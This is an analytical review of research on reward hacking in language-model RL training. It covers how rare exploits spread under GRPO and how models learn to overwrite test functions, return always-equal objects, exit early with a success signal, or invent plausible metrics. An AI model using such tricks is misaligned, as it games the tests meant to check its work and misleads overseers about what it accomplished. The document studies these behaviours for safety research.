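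A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%. The company defined the takeover as the word's share crossing 50%, so the variance had to peak at nearly the same time. At the observed peaks, the word's share was between 34% and 58%. That spread is unsurprising, because the variance at 34% is already 90% of its maximum.

Growth under all three laws is also steepest at 50%, so researchers cannot use the variance peak to tell which law applies. The peak also comes too late to serve as an early warning, because about half of the texts already contain the word by then. The small rise in variance before the peak adds no information beyond the word's growing share, and in a real run researchers would have to know which behaviour to look for.

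### Is any exploit too rare to spread?

Prime Intellect concludes from the story runs that there is "no rarity floor", meaning that rarity slows an exploit but doesn't prevent it. The growth laws imply the same for any rewarded strategy with a probability above zero, but only if training lasts long enough. At 128 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-million strategy would take about 7,800 steps on average to first appear, and this run lasted 100 steps.

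The evidence for the claim comes from six words, one story prompt and one small model. The rarest word appeared at least once before training and was still in fewer than half of the stories when the run ended. A better test would include words that never appear in tens of thousands of samples. It would be cheap, since the company puts the cost of a run at $0.64, or about $38 for ten repeats of each of the six words.

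In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research organisation EleutherAI trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 750 programming problems with flawed verifiers that allowed 26 kinds of exploit. Across many variations of the training, the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem that contained bugs the verifier missed.

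A secret word works on every prompt, so each success makes the same simple behaviour more likely on all of them. With 26 kinds of exploit, a success on one problem may not help on the next, and EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models in particular generalise poorly from one exploit to another. A tendency to exploit verifiers could then be fairly common overall while each particular exploit stays too rare for its use to grow quickly. Timing also depends on training settings as well as frequency, since *SimHack* (2026) finds that the same starting model can begin hacking at very different times when those settings change.

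Large models can amplify arbitrary words too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing either word higher than answers to the same problem with neither. During training, the words became more common in answers given with the nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion in answers given without it. But OpenAI says the habit crept in over several generations of models, and suspects that later training on the models' own answers reinforced it. The case therefore doesn't show a sudden takeover within a single run.

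## Coding models that learn to tamper with their tests

Tampering with a test suite takes more skill than writing a secret word. A model earns the reward the first time it writes the word, but a clumsy attempt at tampering can leave the program still failing its tests. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models the opportunity to tamper. Both failed at first, mostly stopped trying, and later tried again with a method that worked.

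### Three phases

Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models date from late 2024, before RLVR became a standard part of training, so any tampering should come from the experiment. They were trained with GRPO for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. An answer could also replace the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested this.

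Until about step 10, many rollouts replaced the test function, but most replacements contained real checks that the model's own program failed. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly submitted ordinary solutions, few of them correct. They then returned to replacing the test function, now with a version that reported success without checking anything, and this soon became the dominant behavior. The three phases appeared in all five random seeds for both models. By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered on 99.9% of test problems when the loophole was available. With the loophole closed, it solved only 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without the loophole.

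### What a failed first attempt changes

Tampering was common here from the first step, whereas in the simplest version of the amplification account it is rare until a lucky success starts its rise. Only successful tampering was rare. Its frequency is the probability that an answer includes its own test function multiplied by the probability that that function can't fail.

The early tampering may have been accidental. Programmers often put a few tests below their code, and a model that has learned this habit would replace the official tests without trying to cheat. Wu and Tang's example from Phi-4-mini at step 5 seems to fit this explanation. It contains three plausible checks, and the program fails because one of them expects the wrong answer.

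If so, successful tampering could grow steadily during the honest middle phase even as tampering overall declines. Suppose 40% of rollouts include a test function at first and 1% of those functions can't fail. Successful tampering then occurs in 0.4% of all rollouts, or about one per step. If training reduces test functions to 5% of rollouts but raises the share that can't fail to 20%, successful tampering grows to 1% of rollouts while tampering overall drops by seven-eighths. Wu and Tang suggest instead that the honest attempts taught the models more about what counts as a passable answer, but they offer no direct evidence for this. It would help to count, at every step, the test functions that can't fail. Steady growth from the start would point to amplification, while a first appearance near step 25 would point to late discovery or a newly learned skill.

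Differences in timing between runs could also help show whether the models were waiting for a lucky first sample. If they were, the standard deviation of the wait would be about equal to its average, so with an average of 25 steps, some runs would take off within 5 steps and others after 60. Wu and Tang report the same pattern in every seed but don't say how much the timing varied.

They tested why the models returned to tampering. When trained on easy and medium problems instead of medium and hard ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly until the end of training, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, still went back to tampering. On this easier mix, they then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, both models began tampering successfully earlier. This is good evidence that honest success holds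 back an exploit, because the limit weakened the reinforcement of honest solving without changing the problems or the loophole. Prime Intellect's keyword likewise spread more slowly when the model could still improve at the visible task.

### An exploit that starts at 0.09%

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, designed a similar loophole that their model, Qwen3-4B, would rarely use before training. The prompt mentions the function that will test the answer, and if the answer defines its own version of that function, the new version overrides the original. Before training, the model did or attempted this in only 0.09% of its answers.

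The researchers trained it with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with 256 rollouts per step. They counted a run as hacked once exploits outnumbered correct answers within a step. Every run without a countermeasure reached that point around steps 80 to 100. In the final evaluation, the trained models cheated on 79% of problems, even though the test function now had different names. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also overrode the tests.

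At a rate of 0.09%, about one step in five contains such an answer, so the first should appear within about five steps. Nearly all of the 80 to 100 steps would then be amplification. However, the 0.09% includes failed attempts. If only a tenth of these answers would have earned the reward, the first rewarded exploit would take 44 steps on average, about half of the 80 to 100.

As one countermeasure, the researchers removed every confirmed exploit from the updates. The trained models then cheated in 0.9% of cases instead of 79%, so the takeover depended on reinforcing the exploits. Even without that reinforcement, attempts to override the tests still increased. Correct answers that also overrode the tests stayed in the updates, so overriding could spread along with them, much as Alice's refusals did in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues.

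### Easier problems

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, varied problem difficulty by comparing three training sets of equal size, on which Qwen3-4B initially solved 20%, 38% or 49% of the problems. Each setting had ten runs of 400 steps. Without countermeasures, all ten runs on the hardest set learned the exploit, compared with six of ten on the easiest. On the easiest set, the exploit also became dominant 70 steps later on average.

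The GRPO growth law predicts a delay of roughly this size. Suppose a rare exploit always passes and honest attempts pass with probability h. The average update to the exploit's logit is then proportional to the exploit's share of rollouts times √((1 − h)/h). The square root is 2.0 when h is 20% and 1.02 when h is 49%, so the takeover should take about twice as long on the easiest set. The 70-step delay lengthens it from 80 to 100 steps in the earlier experiment to 150 to 170, or about 1.8 times as long. The close match is partly luck, because h differs between problems and rises during training.

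The researchers count a run as hacked only when exploits outnumber correct answers, which also adds some delay, especially on easier problems, where there are more correct answers. This effect is small, though, because an exploit grows quickly once it is common. Under the GRPO law, the rise from 20% to 50% takes less than 5% of the time from 0.09% to 50%.

The four runs that never learned the exploit are harder to explain. Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set to 800 steps and saw only minor differences in the final hacking rates, so more time apparently didn't help. Under the basic growth laws, a strategy with higher reward eventually takes over. But an exploit has no advantage on a problem that every honest rollout already solves, and this training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Either could keep a rare exploit from spreading, even though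 Prime Intellect found no minimum frequency that its keyword needed in order to spread.

### Identical recipes, different onsets

*SimHack* has the largest collection of such runs, with 325 runs, about 75,000 steps and more than 19 million rollouts. It trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, again on medium and hard LeetCode problems. In 305 of the runs, the model could override the tests as in *Steering RL Training*. In the other 20, the verifier also accepted programs that passed only the examples printed in the problem. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit, counting some failed attempts.

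A starting model that exploited the loophole more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that exploited it less. Starting frequency is therefore not the only cause of the timing. Under the growth laws, the takeover time also depends on how often honest attempts succeed and how large the updates are, and both can differ between models.

Repeated runs with the same settings also reached onset at different steps. For eight recipes (combinations of starting model, problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts), the researchers split ten real runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The two medians differed by 24% on average. Small timing differences between single runs, such as many of those in the keyword experiment, therefore mean little.

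In the 20 runs with the second loophole, faulty attempts at a real solution were fairly common among the early answers that passed only the printed examples, while programs that cheated by listing the expected outputs were much rarer. The cheating programs still came to dominate, likely because a list of the right outputs passes the examples every time and so receives more reward on average than a faulty program, which passes only by luck.

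### How the simulator works

The simulator in *SimHack*, also called SimHack, predicts when hacking will begin under a new training recipe before anyone trains the model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, an exploit, or anything else, rather than the model's billions of weights.

For the first loophole, the researchers estimate the starting probabilities from 1,024 answers per problem. If a behaviour never appears, they give it a small positive probability. At each simulated step, the program draws a set of rollouts for each problem the recipe schedules, using that problem's three probabilities, and scores them as GRPO would.

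The program then updates all the problems, including those outside the current batch. It works with two log-odds per problem, one comparing correct answers with the "anything else" category and one comparing exploits with it. If Δ is the distance that training has moved one of these log-odds from its starting value, the basic update is

Δ ← (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where η is the learning rate. The term b adds a new push, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already accumulated. The program calculates both from the scores in the batch, using fitted numbers for how strongly each behaviour on each problem influences other problems and responds to them. A rewarded exploit on one problem can therefore make exploits more likely on a problem that the model has not yet met. Finally, the softmax function turns the log-odds back into probabilities, and the next step begins. (The full version also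 smooths the updates over time.)

The GRPO growth law is a special case of the update. If exploits always pass and everything else fails, the average push on an exploit with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), as under that law. The simulator also includes variation between problems and fits the strengths to data.

The simulator gives every behaviour a positive probability on every problem from the start. Its predictions therefore test whether amplification is enough to describe the timing of these runs, but provide little evidence about discovery.

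### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe, then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. They compared the median of 100 simulated runs per recipe with real runs. The average error was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.85 (1 would mean a perfect ordering). For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, which gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67.

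| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Simulator's error | Error when predicting from five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, seed 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, seed 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most exploited problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most exploited problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
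| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |

The zero errors in the first row probably result from how the researchers record onset. When a run never reaches onset, they set it to the final step, so both errors would be zero if most of the real and simulated runs never reached it. Without that row, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

The simulator does less well at predicting unusually early onsets, which matter most for safety. Its estimate of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset scored barely better than an estimate from five real runs (0.079 against 0.083, where lower is better), and it scored worse on three of the eight recipes. The simulator also needs about a million answers from the larger model to set its starting probabilities, as many as about 4,000 training steps would produce.

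### Do exploits and correct answers follow the same rule?

The simulator uses one equation for correct answers and exploits, but this isn't direct support for a shared learning dynamic, because the researchers chose the equation in advance and fitted separate parameters for the two behaviours. If the parameters were similar, success would reinforce and spread both behaviours in much the same way, but the paper doesn't report their values. Its main accuracy result concerns only the onset of exploits.

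Exploits may spread between problems more readily than correct solutions do, because a test function that never fails works on every problem, while a correct solution to one problem may be of little use on the next. This could happen even if reward reinforces both behaviours equally on the problem where they occur.

The paper does use one set of fitted values to find the problems whose exploits most encourage cheating on other problems, and it prints answers to the top three. One answer lists outputs for particular inputs. The other two are very short programs that could just be poor attempts, so the examples don't clearly show what the model carries from one problem to another.

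A stronger test would fit the simulator twice, once with separate parameters for the two behaviours and once with shared ones, and compare how well each version predicts their growth in new runs. If the shared version predicted no worse, that would support a common dynamic. The researchers plan to release the step-by-step records of their runs, which would make this test possible without further training.

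### Rollouts, learning rate and problem order

More rollouts per problem could make tampering start earlier. The researchers attribute this to a better chance of finding a rare exploit, but larger groups also reinforce the exploit more strongly once it is found. For a very rare exploit on problems where everything else fails, GRPO's average push toward the exploit is proportional to √(G − 1), where G is the group size. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles this push and so roughly halves the number of steps before the exploit dominates. Each step uses four times as many rollouts, however, so the total number of rollouts needed roughly doubles.

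If the zero errors in the table mean what they appear to, lowering the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ was enough by itself to keep most runs below the threshold until training ended. Smaller updates stretch out the whole growth curve, so these runs may have ended while the curve was still flat and be no safer in the long term.

Reward hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than with many of the other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until the model has already found an exploit, and few honest answers then compete with that exploit. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems help, which is compatible with this result because they made the whole training set easier instead of moving the hard problems to the end.

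The researchers also designed several new orders and used the simulator to choose the four most promising. In real training, these delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders, and the share of honest correct solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. All eight orders used the same problems, reward and starting model. If the order alone can nearly double the time to onset, then reasoning appearing at step 30 in one study and cheating at step 90 in another is no evidence that the two have different dynamics.

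### Knowing about an exploit and trying it

These experiments used small models and deliberately simple loopholes. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that one of the company's models learned to exploit its own coding environments after researchers told the model about the exploits, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in earlier training. Outsiders can't rerun this experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights or the details of the training environments.

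Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. They used programming problems that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had failed to solve in one try, so the models could rarely earn reward honestly. The verifier had three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to exploit them in most training settings.

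In the second version of the experiment, Golechha and colleagues left the exploits out of the prompt and instead trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the models now mentioned these exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, up from 0% to 7%. They still used the exploits extremely rarely on programming problems, though the original models had never used them at all. Each model then went through two runs of reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models learned to cheat in both runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either.

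A configuration mistake produced another set of runs, in which models that had seen the documents also received the description in the prompt. In these runs, the GPT-OSS models learned to cheat too. Before reinforcement learning, when the prompt described the exploits, the GPT-OSS models that had seen the documents cheated more often than the original GPT-OSS models. This was generally not true of the Olmo models. If the documents and the description together made cheating common enough to appear in training, the result fits the amplification account, in which reward can only strengthen behavior that a model samples, and a model with good knowledge of an exploit may still never sample it during training.

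In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) repeated the document version with four other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They trained each model for 500 steps with GRPO on hard programming problems and identified exploits with a second, stricter verifier that did not affect the reward. All four learned to cheat, although Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started later and cheated less often than the others.

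The models also settled on different exploits. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early with a signal of success, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed how the test program reported failures. Both exploits earned the same reward when they succeeded, so reward alone can't explain the preference. One possible explanation is that each model started out using its preferred exploit more often, since Barzdukas and colleagues proved that among equally rewarded strategies, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. Another is that each model was better at carrying out the exploit it settled on.

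Both teams found that forbidding the exploits in the prompt delayed cheating without preventing it. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo-7B. The model learned to cheat soonest when the prompt told it to cheat and latest when the prompt forbade cheating. The prompts didn't change the reward, so they probably affected the timing by making the exploit more or less common at the start of training. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model also sped up the learning, as expected if the penalty slows the amplification of exploits.

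In some of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the model learned to cheat, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and with further training it learned to cheat again, more robustly. None of the growth laws predict this pattern. The researchers have no explanation for it and say it may simply be a fault in the training. A similar collapse followed the jump on the REGEX puzzles, where the model had learned to solve the task honestly, so models can lose well-rewarded honest strategies too.

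## What builds up before a model exploits often

A model can learn about an exploit and still hardly ever use it, as did the models that Golechha and colleagues trained on documents. The growth laws don't describe this stage, because they treat an exploit as a finished strategy whose share of the rollouts rises. Exploiting a verifier might instead be a skill that a model builds in stages, much as planning follows reliable calculation in the two-phase account of reasoning. A June 2026 study of *proxy reward internalization* supports this view, because its models learned how their verifier worked before they exploited it often. An April 2026 study by EleutherAI is harder to reconcile with it, because the earliest exploits in that study looked like accidents.

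### Judging the program, the verifier and the gap

The "proxy reward" is the reward for passing a flawed test suite, not for solving the task. In the June study, researchers trained models on programming problems where three exploits worked: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, changing the test program's configuration, and ending the program early with a success signal. They counted a program as a hack if it earned at least 0.8 from the flawed tests and less than 0.1 from a stricter check.

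In their account, a model internalizes the proxy reward by learning to judge whether a program solves the task, predict whether the verifier will accept it, and explain how a program could pass the tests without solving the task.

The researchers measured these abilities in three ways. First, two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning that the model wrote with its answers. Second, at successive checkpoints, the researchers showed the model the same set of hacked programs, without any test results, and asked it one question per ability. The same two judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and the combined score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4. Third, the researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activations that separated high-scoring examples from low-scoring ones.

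About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model recognised under direct questioning did not appear in its own reasoning. But the questions give the model some help, since it is asked outright whether the program could pass a limited check despite failing the task. The combined score therefore measures what a model can explain when asked, which may be more than it considers while writing a program.

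### Understanding first, frequent hacking later

Measured by direct questioning, the three abilities reached the study's threshold of 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164.

The first ability's score depends on how clearly the model judges a program, whether or not the judgement is right, so its early appearance is less impressive than it seems. At step 40, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacked programs as correct solutions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 14%, and the model acknowledged the failure in 74% of cases. The model therefore began to view the hacks accurately much later than step 27.

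The 40-step lead also depends on treating hacking as having started only when its rate reached 25%, which is late in the growth curve. If hacking followed the GRPO law from a starting rate between 0.1% and 1% and reached 25% at step 164, its rate would already have been between 1% and 7% by step 124. In that case, the model could have learned to explain exploits partly because rewarded exploits were becoming more common in its own rollouts.

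The researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by combined score and current hacking rate to test whether the score predicts anything that the current rate doesn't. The table gives the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score | Hacking now: below 5% | 5% to 15% | 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

In every column, a higher score goes with more hacking later. The difference is most striking in the first column, but it is also easiest to explain there without any effect of understanding, because "below 5%" covers very different positions on the growth curve. Under the GRPO law, a strategy takes twice as long to get from 0.5% to 4% as from 4% to 50%. If the high-scoring checkpoints were mostly near 4% and the low-scoring ones near 0.5%, that alone would produce a large difference in later hacking.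 The last column is harder to explain this way. An exploit that already appears in 15% to 30% of rollouts should be growing at nearly its fastest, yet hacking at the low-scoring checkpoints was still only 25% after another 20 steps.

### Changing the reward in the middle of training

At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of the time, the researchers made copies of it and kept training them with different rewards. They rewarded one copy only for programs that passed the stricter check. Its hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the combined score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

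The researchers see this rebound as consistent with the model keeping its understanding of the exploit while the behaviour faded. But the second climb may have been faster just because it started from a higher rate, 3%. Under the GRPO law, the first climb would take 7.5 times as long as the second if the original run started at about 0.09%, which is a plausible rate for an exploit.

Other copies give better evidence that understanding matters. When the researchers closed two of the three exploits, hacking moved to the third. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did. Both measures cover the same short period, so this lead doesn't depend on a comparison with the start of training, though it could depend on the thresholds.

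The researchers also removed the directions associated with all three abilities from the activations. This lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Accuracy on programming problems with no verifier to consider fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. The intervention also made ordinary failures more common, but it is still the strongest evidence in the study that the abilities contribute to hacking and are not just a by-product of it.

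However, understanding alone doesn't make a model hack often. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with the highest combined score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. A model may need some understanding before it hacks often, but whether it does also depends on its other tendencies.

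### The first exploits may be accidents

EleutherAI wanted to detect exploits while they were still too rare to observe directly. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on programs that exploit flawed verifiers, then tested the model on other kinds of exploit. The fine-tuning was supervised and used no reward, which made the learning curve more predictable. At several checkpoints, EleutherAI also searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

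| Checkpoint | Measured exploit rate | Estimate from deliberate reasoning | Exploits searched | Share with no exploit-related word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0.0000003% | – | – |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0.005% | 4 | 75% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0.000005% | 56 | 62.5% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 1.2% | 192 | 16.7% |

The 75% at checkpoint 6 is three exploits out of four, so the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. At checkpoint 15, which is better evidence, 35 of 56 exploits lacked exploit-related words, so the true share is probably between about 50% and 75% if the cases are independent. When exploit-related words did occur, the first one also came earlier in the reasoning at the later checkpoint, at a median of 74% of the way through at checkpoint 15 and 41% at checkpoint 44.

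A model may exploit a verifier by accident. One of the two exploits observed at checkpoint 1 was of a type that only requires a certain phrase to appear somewhere in the program, even in a comment. EleutherAI's problems contain hints about the flaws, often written to look like specifications or error messages, so a model might trigger such an exploit by following the apparent specification without trying to cheat. Four other types, which generally required more complicated steps such as reading the expected answer out of the running test program, did not appear until checkpoint 25.

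A model can plan an exploit without using exploit-related words. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits by finished models that show their reasoning, but these rationales often present the exploit as a practical choice. One model, short of time, wrote "I can generate plausible metrics based on the class distribution". A search for words like "cheat" would miss this plan to invent results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that finished models exploit deliberately, because their reasoning acknowledges the rules first and a model that hacks once almost always hacks again. The repetition is weaker evidence than the reasoning, because a habit strengthened by reward would also repeat, even if it didn't begin with a plan.

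### Why estimates based on deliberate reasoning were too low

The estimates in the table come from importance sampling, a way to measure a rare event by making it common and then correcting for having done so. EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, and collected the reasoning that this "donor" then wrote. It gave the first few words of that reasoning to the model under study and let the model finish. The estimate is the average of

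E × p(y)/q(y),

where E is 1 if the result is an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the studied model would have written the opening y by itself, and q(y) is the donor's probability of writing it.

Suppose the donor starts one answer in ten with a plan to fool the verifier, while the studied model does so once in a million. Each exploit that follows such an opening then counts as only 1/100,000. Suppose also that the studied model uses a particular innocent opening once in ten answers, and the donor uses it once in a million. An exploit that follows it should count 100,000 times, but a few thousand samples will almost never include one. The formula is therefore correct on average over unlimited samples, but with a realistic number it leaves out the exploits that begin innocently.

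At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by roughly two to five orders of magnitude. This is consistent with most early exploits being accidents but doesn't prove it, because the method would also miss deliberate exploits if the model worded its plans differently from the donor or thought of them late in its reasoning. The method is also noisy, and some later estimates exceeded 100%.

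The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which kinds of exploit would pass a rate of 10%. With three early checkpoints or fewer, this method ranked all the kinds that passed 10% above the rest. The test was easy, since it covered only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not pass 10% came from models that had never trained on exploits. But the result suggests that a deliberate route to an exploit can become steadily more likely while accidents still produce most of the exploits.

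### From accident to method

The two studies are compatible if the first rewarded exploits are accidental and the model's understanding grows before the visible jump in exploits. At EleutherAI's initial rate of 0.029%, a training run with 256 rollouts per step would produce an exploit about every 13 steps. These exploits need not be planned, because the verifier accepts both accidental and deliberate ones.

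One example from the June study follows this order. After the model discovered the object that equals everything, it first described the hacked program as correct, then expressed uncertainty, and finally wrote that the program failed the task but would pass the tests. The model used the exploit before it described it accurately. Wu and Tang's models likewise started with behaviour that only later became an effective hack, since their first test functions failed their own programs.

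Understanding an exploit could speed up its growth in two ways. A model that knows why the exploit works can carry it out reliably, so it earns more reward on average. The model can also adapt the exploit to problems where it would never have found it by accident. Reward amplifies the behaviour throughout, but the behaviour itself changes. The growth laws assume a constant advantage D, so they would then describe the period just before the jump poorly.

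This sequence remains a conjecture. EleutherAI's model received no reward, so its accidental exploits could not be reinforced, and its training examples showed it how to exploit. Researchers could test the conjecture in a reinforcement learning run by excluding from the updates only the early exploits whose reasoning shows no sign of a plan. If accidents start the process, this should considerably delay the point at which hacking becomes frequent. If the timing doesn't change, the first useful rewards must come from deliberate attempts.

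### Qwen models that could exploit but rarely did

In EleutherAI's experiments, Qwen3 models barely learned to exploit flawed verifiers through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for exploits. Letting a model revise its answer after feedback did not change this. In one run, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers, a rough measure of hacking, grew one-fifth as fast as the reward itself.

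Lack of skill doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to frequent exploitation. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%, despite showing similar ability when asked.

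This negative result applies to one environment, not to Qwen models in general. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to override its tests within about 100 steps, in an environment where the same loophole worked on every problem.

A later EleutherAI experiment suggests what had been missing. It used *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B completed in August 2026 and trained first on about 73,000 documents describing reward hacking, then on ordinary conversations. Before reinforcement learning, this model exploited 2.1% of the time when the prompt asked for exploits and described the verifier, compared with 0.9% for the original model. It also solved 7.9% of problems honestly, down from 15.3%, so exploits had fewer honest solutions to compete with.

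Under GRPO, this model moved to almost total exploitation within tens of steps, but only when many of the training problems allowed the three kinds of exploit it already used most. When few did, hacking did not take off. Hu, Wright and colleagues found, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, that training on documents that discuss hacking without demonstrating it can make hacking either more or less common. In EleutherAI's model, the documents roughly tripled the rate of the three exploits that the original Qwen3-8B already favoured. The documents also described ways to read the expected answers from the running test program, but the model did not adopt them.

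## Right and wrong answers rewarded alike in a small multiplication model

In the coding experiments, exploits and honest solutions differ in more than correctness, which makes it hard to tell how reward acts on each. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) removed most of the other differences in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a small model to multiply single digits, using a verifier that gave the same reward for the right product and for one particular wrong number.

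The 64 prompts are the ordered pairs of digits from 2 to 9, and an answer is any of the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". The model is a transformer with 101,706 parameters. It is small enough that the researchers could compute the exact probability of every answer to every prompt at each training step, instead of estimating rare behaviour from samples.

Before reinforcement learning, supervised training taught the model to solve some prompts most of the time and others almost never. Wrong answers that the verifier would later accept made up 3% of the training target. After this stage, the model's average accuracy was 44.1%. Its *hack fraction*, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged, was 0.128.

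The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of the 64 prompts, so it made the same number of errors in every version. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. At one extreme, each prompt had its own. At the other, the verifier accepted the same wrong number for every prompt, for example 37, which is never a correct product here. Li and colleagues call the fraction of prompts for which the verifier accepts a given wrong answer that answer's *universality*.

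### The null model: a filter

The comparison starts from an ideal case that uses KL regularization, a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the policy that best balances reward against this penalty. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

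Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a prompt 8% of the time, an accepted wrong answer 2% of the time, and rejected answers otherwise. With β = 0.2, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by about 148 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. After training, the correct answer rises to 75% and the accepted wrong answer to 19%, while rejected answers fall from 90% to about 6%. The wrong answer is now about nine times as common, but it still makes up a fifth of the accepted answers because training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor.

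In this null model, right and accepted wrong answers follow the same rule. Li and colleagues show that equally rewarded answers also keep the same proportions during training if each update multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The natural-gradient growth law updates probabilities this way, so under it both answers would rise together and reach half of their final levels at the same step.

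The hack fraction, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can rise across all prompts combined even if it stays fixed on each one. In the multiplication model, a pure filter, which leaves those individual fractions unchanged, would raise the pooled fraction by 0.057. This happens because hard prompts tend to have higher hack fractions and contribute few accepted answers before training but many afterwards. A rising pooled fraction is therefore weak evidence that training favours hacking, so the researchers calculated the fraction for each prompt and averaged the results.

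Real training may not reach the filter's result. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without the penalty, every mixture of accepted answers earns full reward, so nothing favours the original proportions. A small penalty favours them only if the model can reproduce the filtered distribution. In his example, the filter would give three accepted answers probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. He compares a policy close to these proportions that passes 93% of the time with a lopsided one that gives a single answer 88% of the time and passes 98% of the time. Once the penalty is small enough, the lopsided policy scores higher on the training objective.

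### How one prompt affects the answers to another

Plain gradient ascent departs from the filter even on a single prompt, because it favours the more common of two equally rewarded answers, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved. Training on many prompts adds another effect, because all the prompts share the same weights. When the model answers 37, the update makes 37 more likely on that prompt if the verifier accepts it and less likely if the verifier rejects it, and usually shifts the probability of 37 in the same direction on other prompts.

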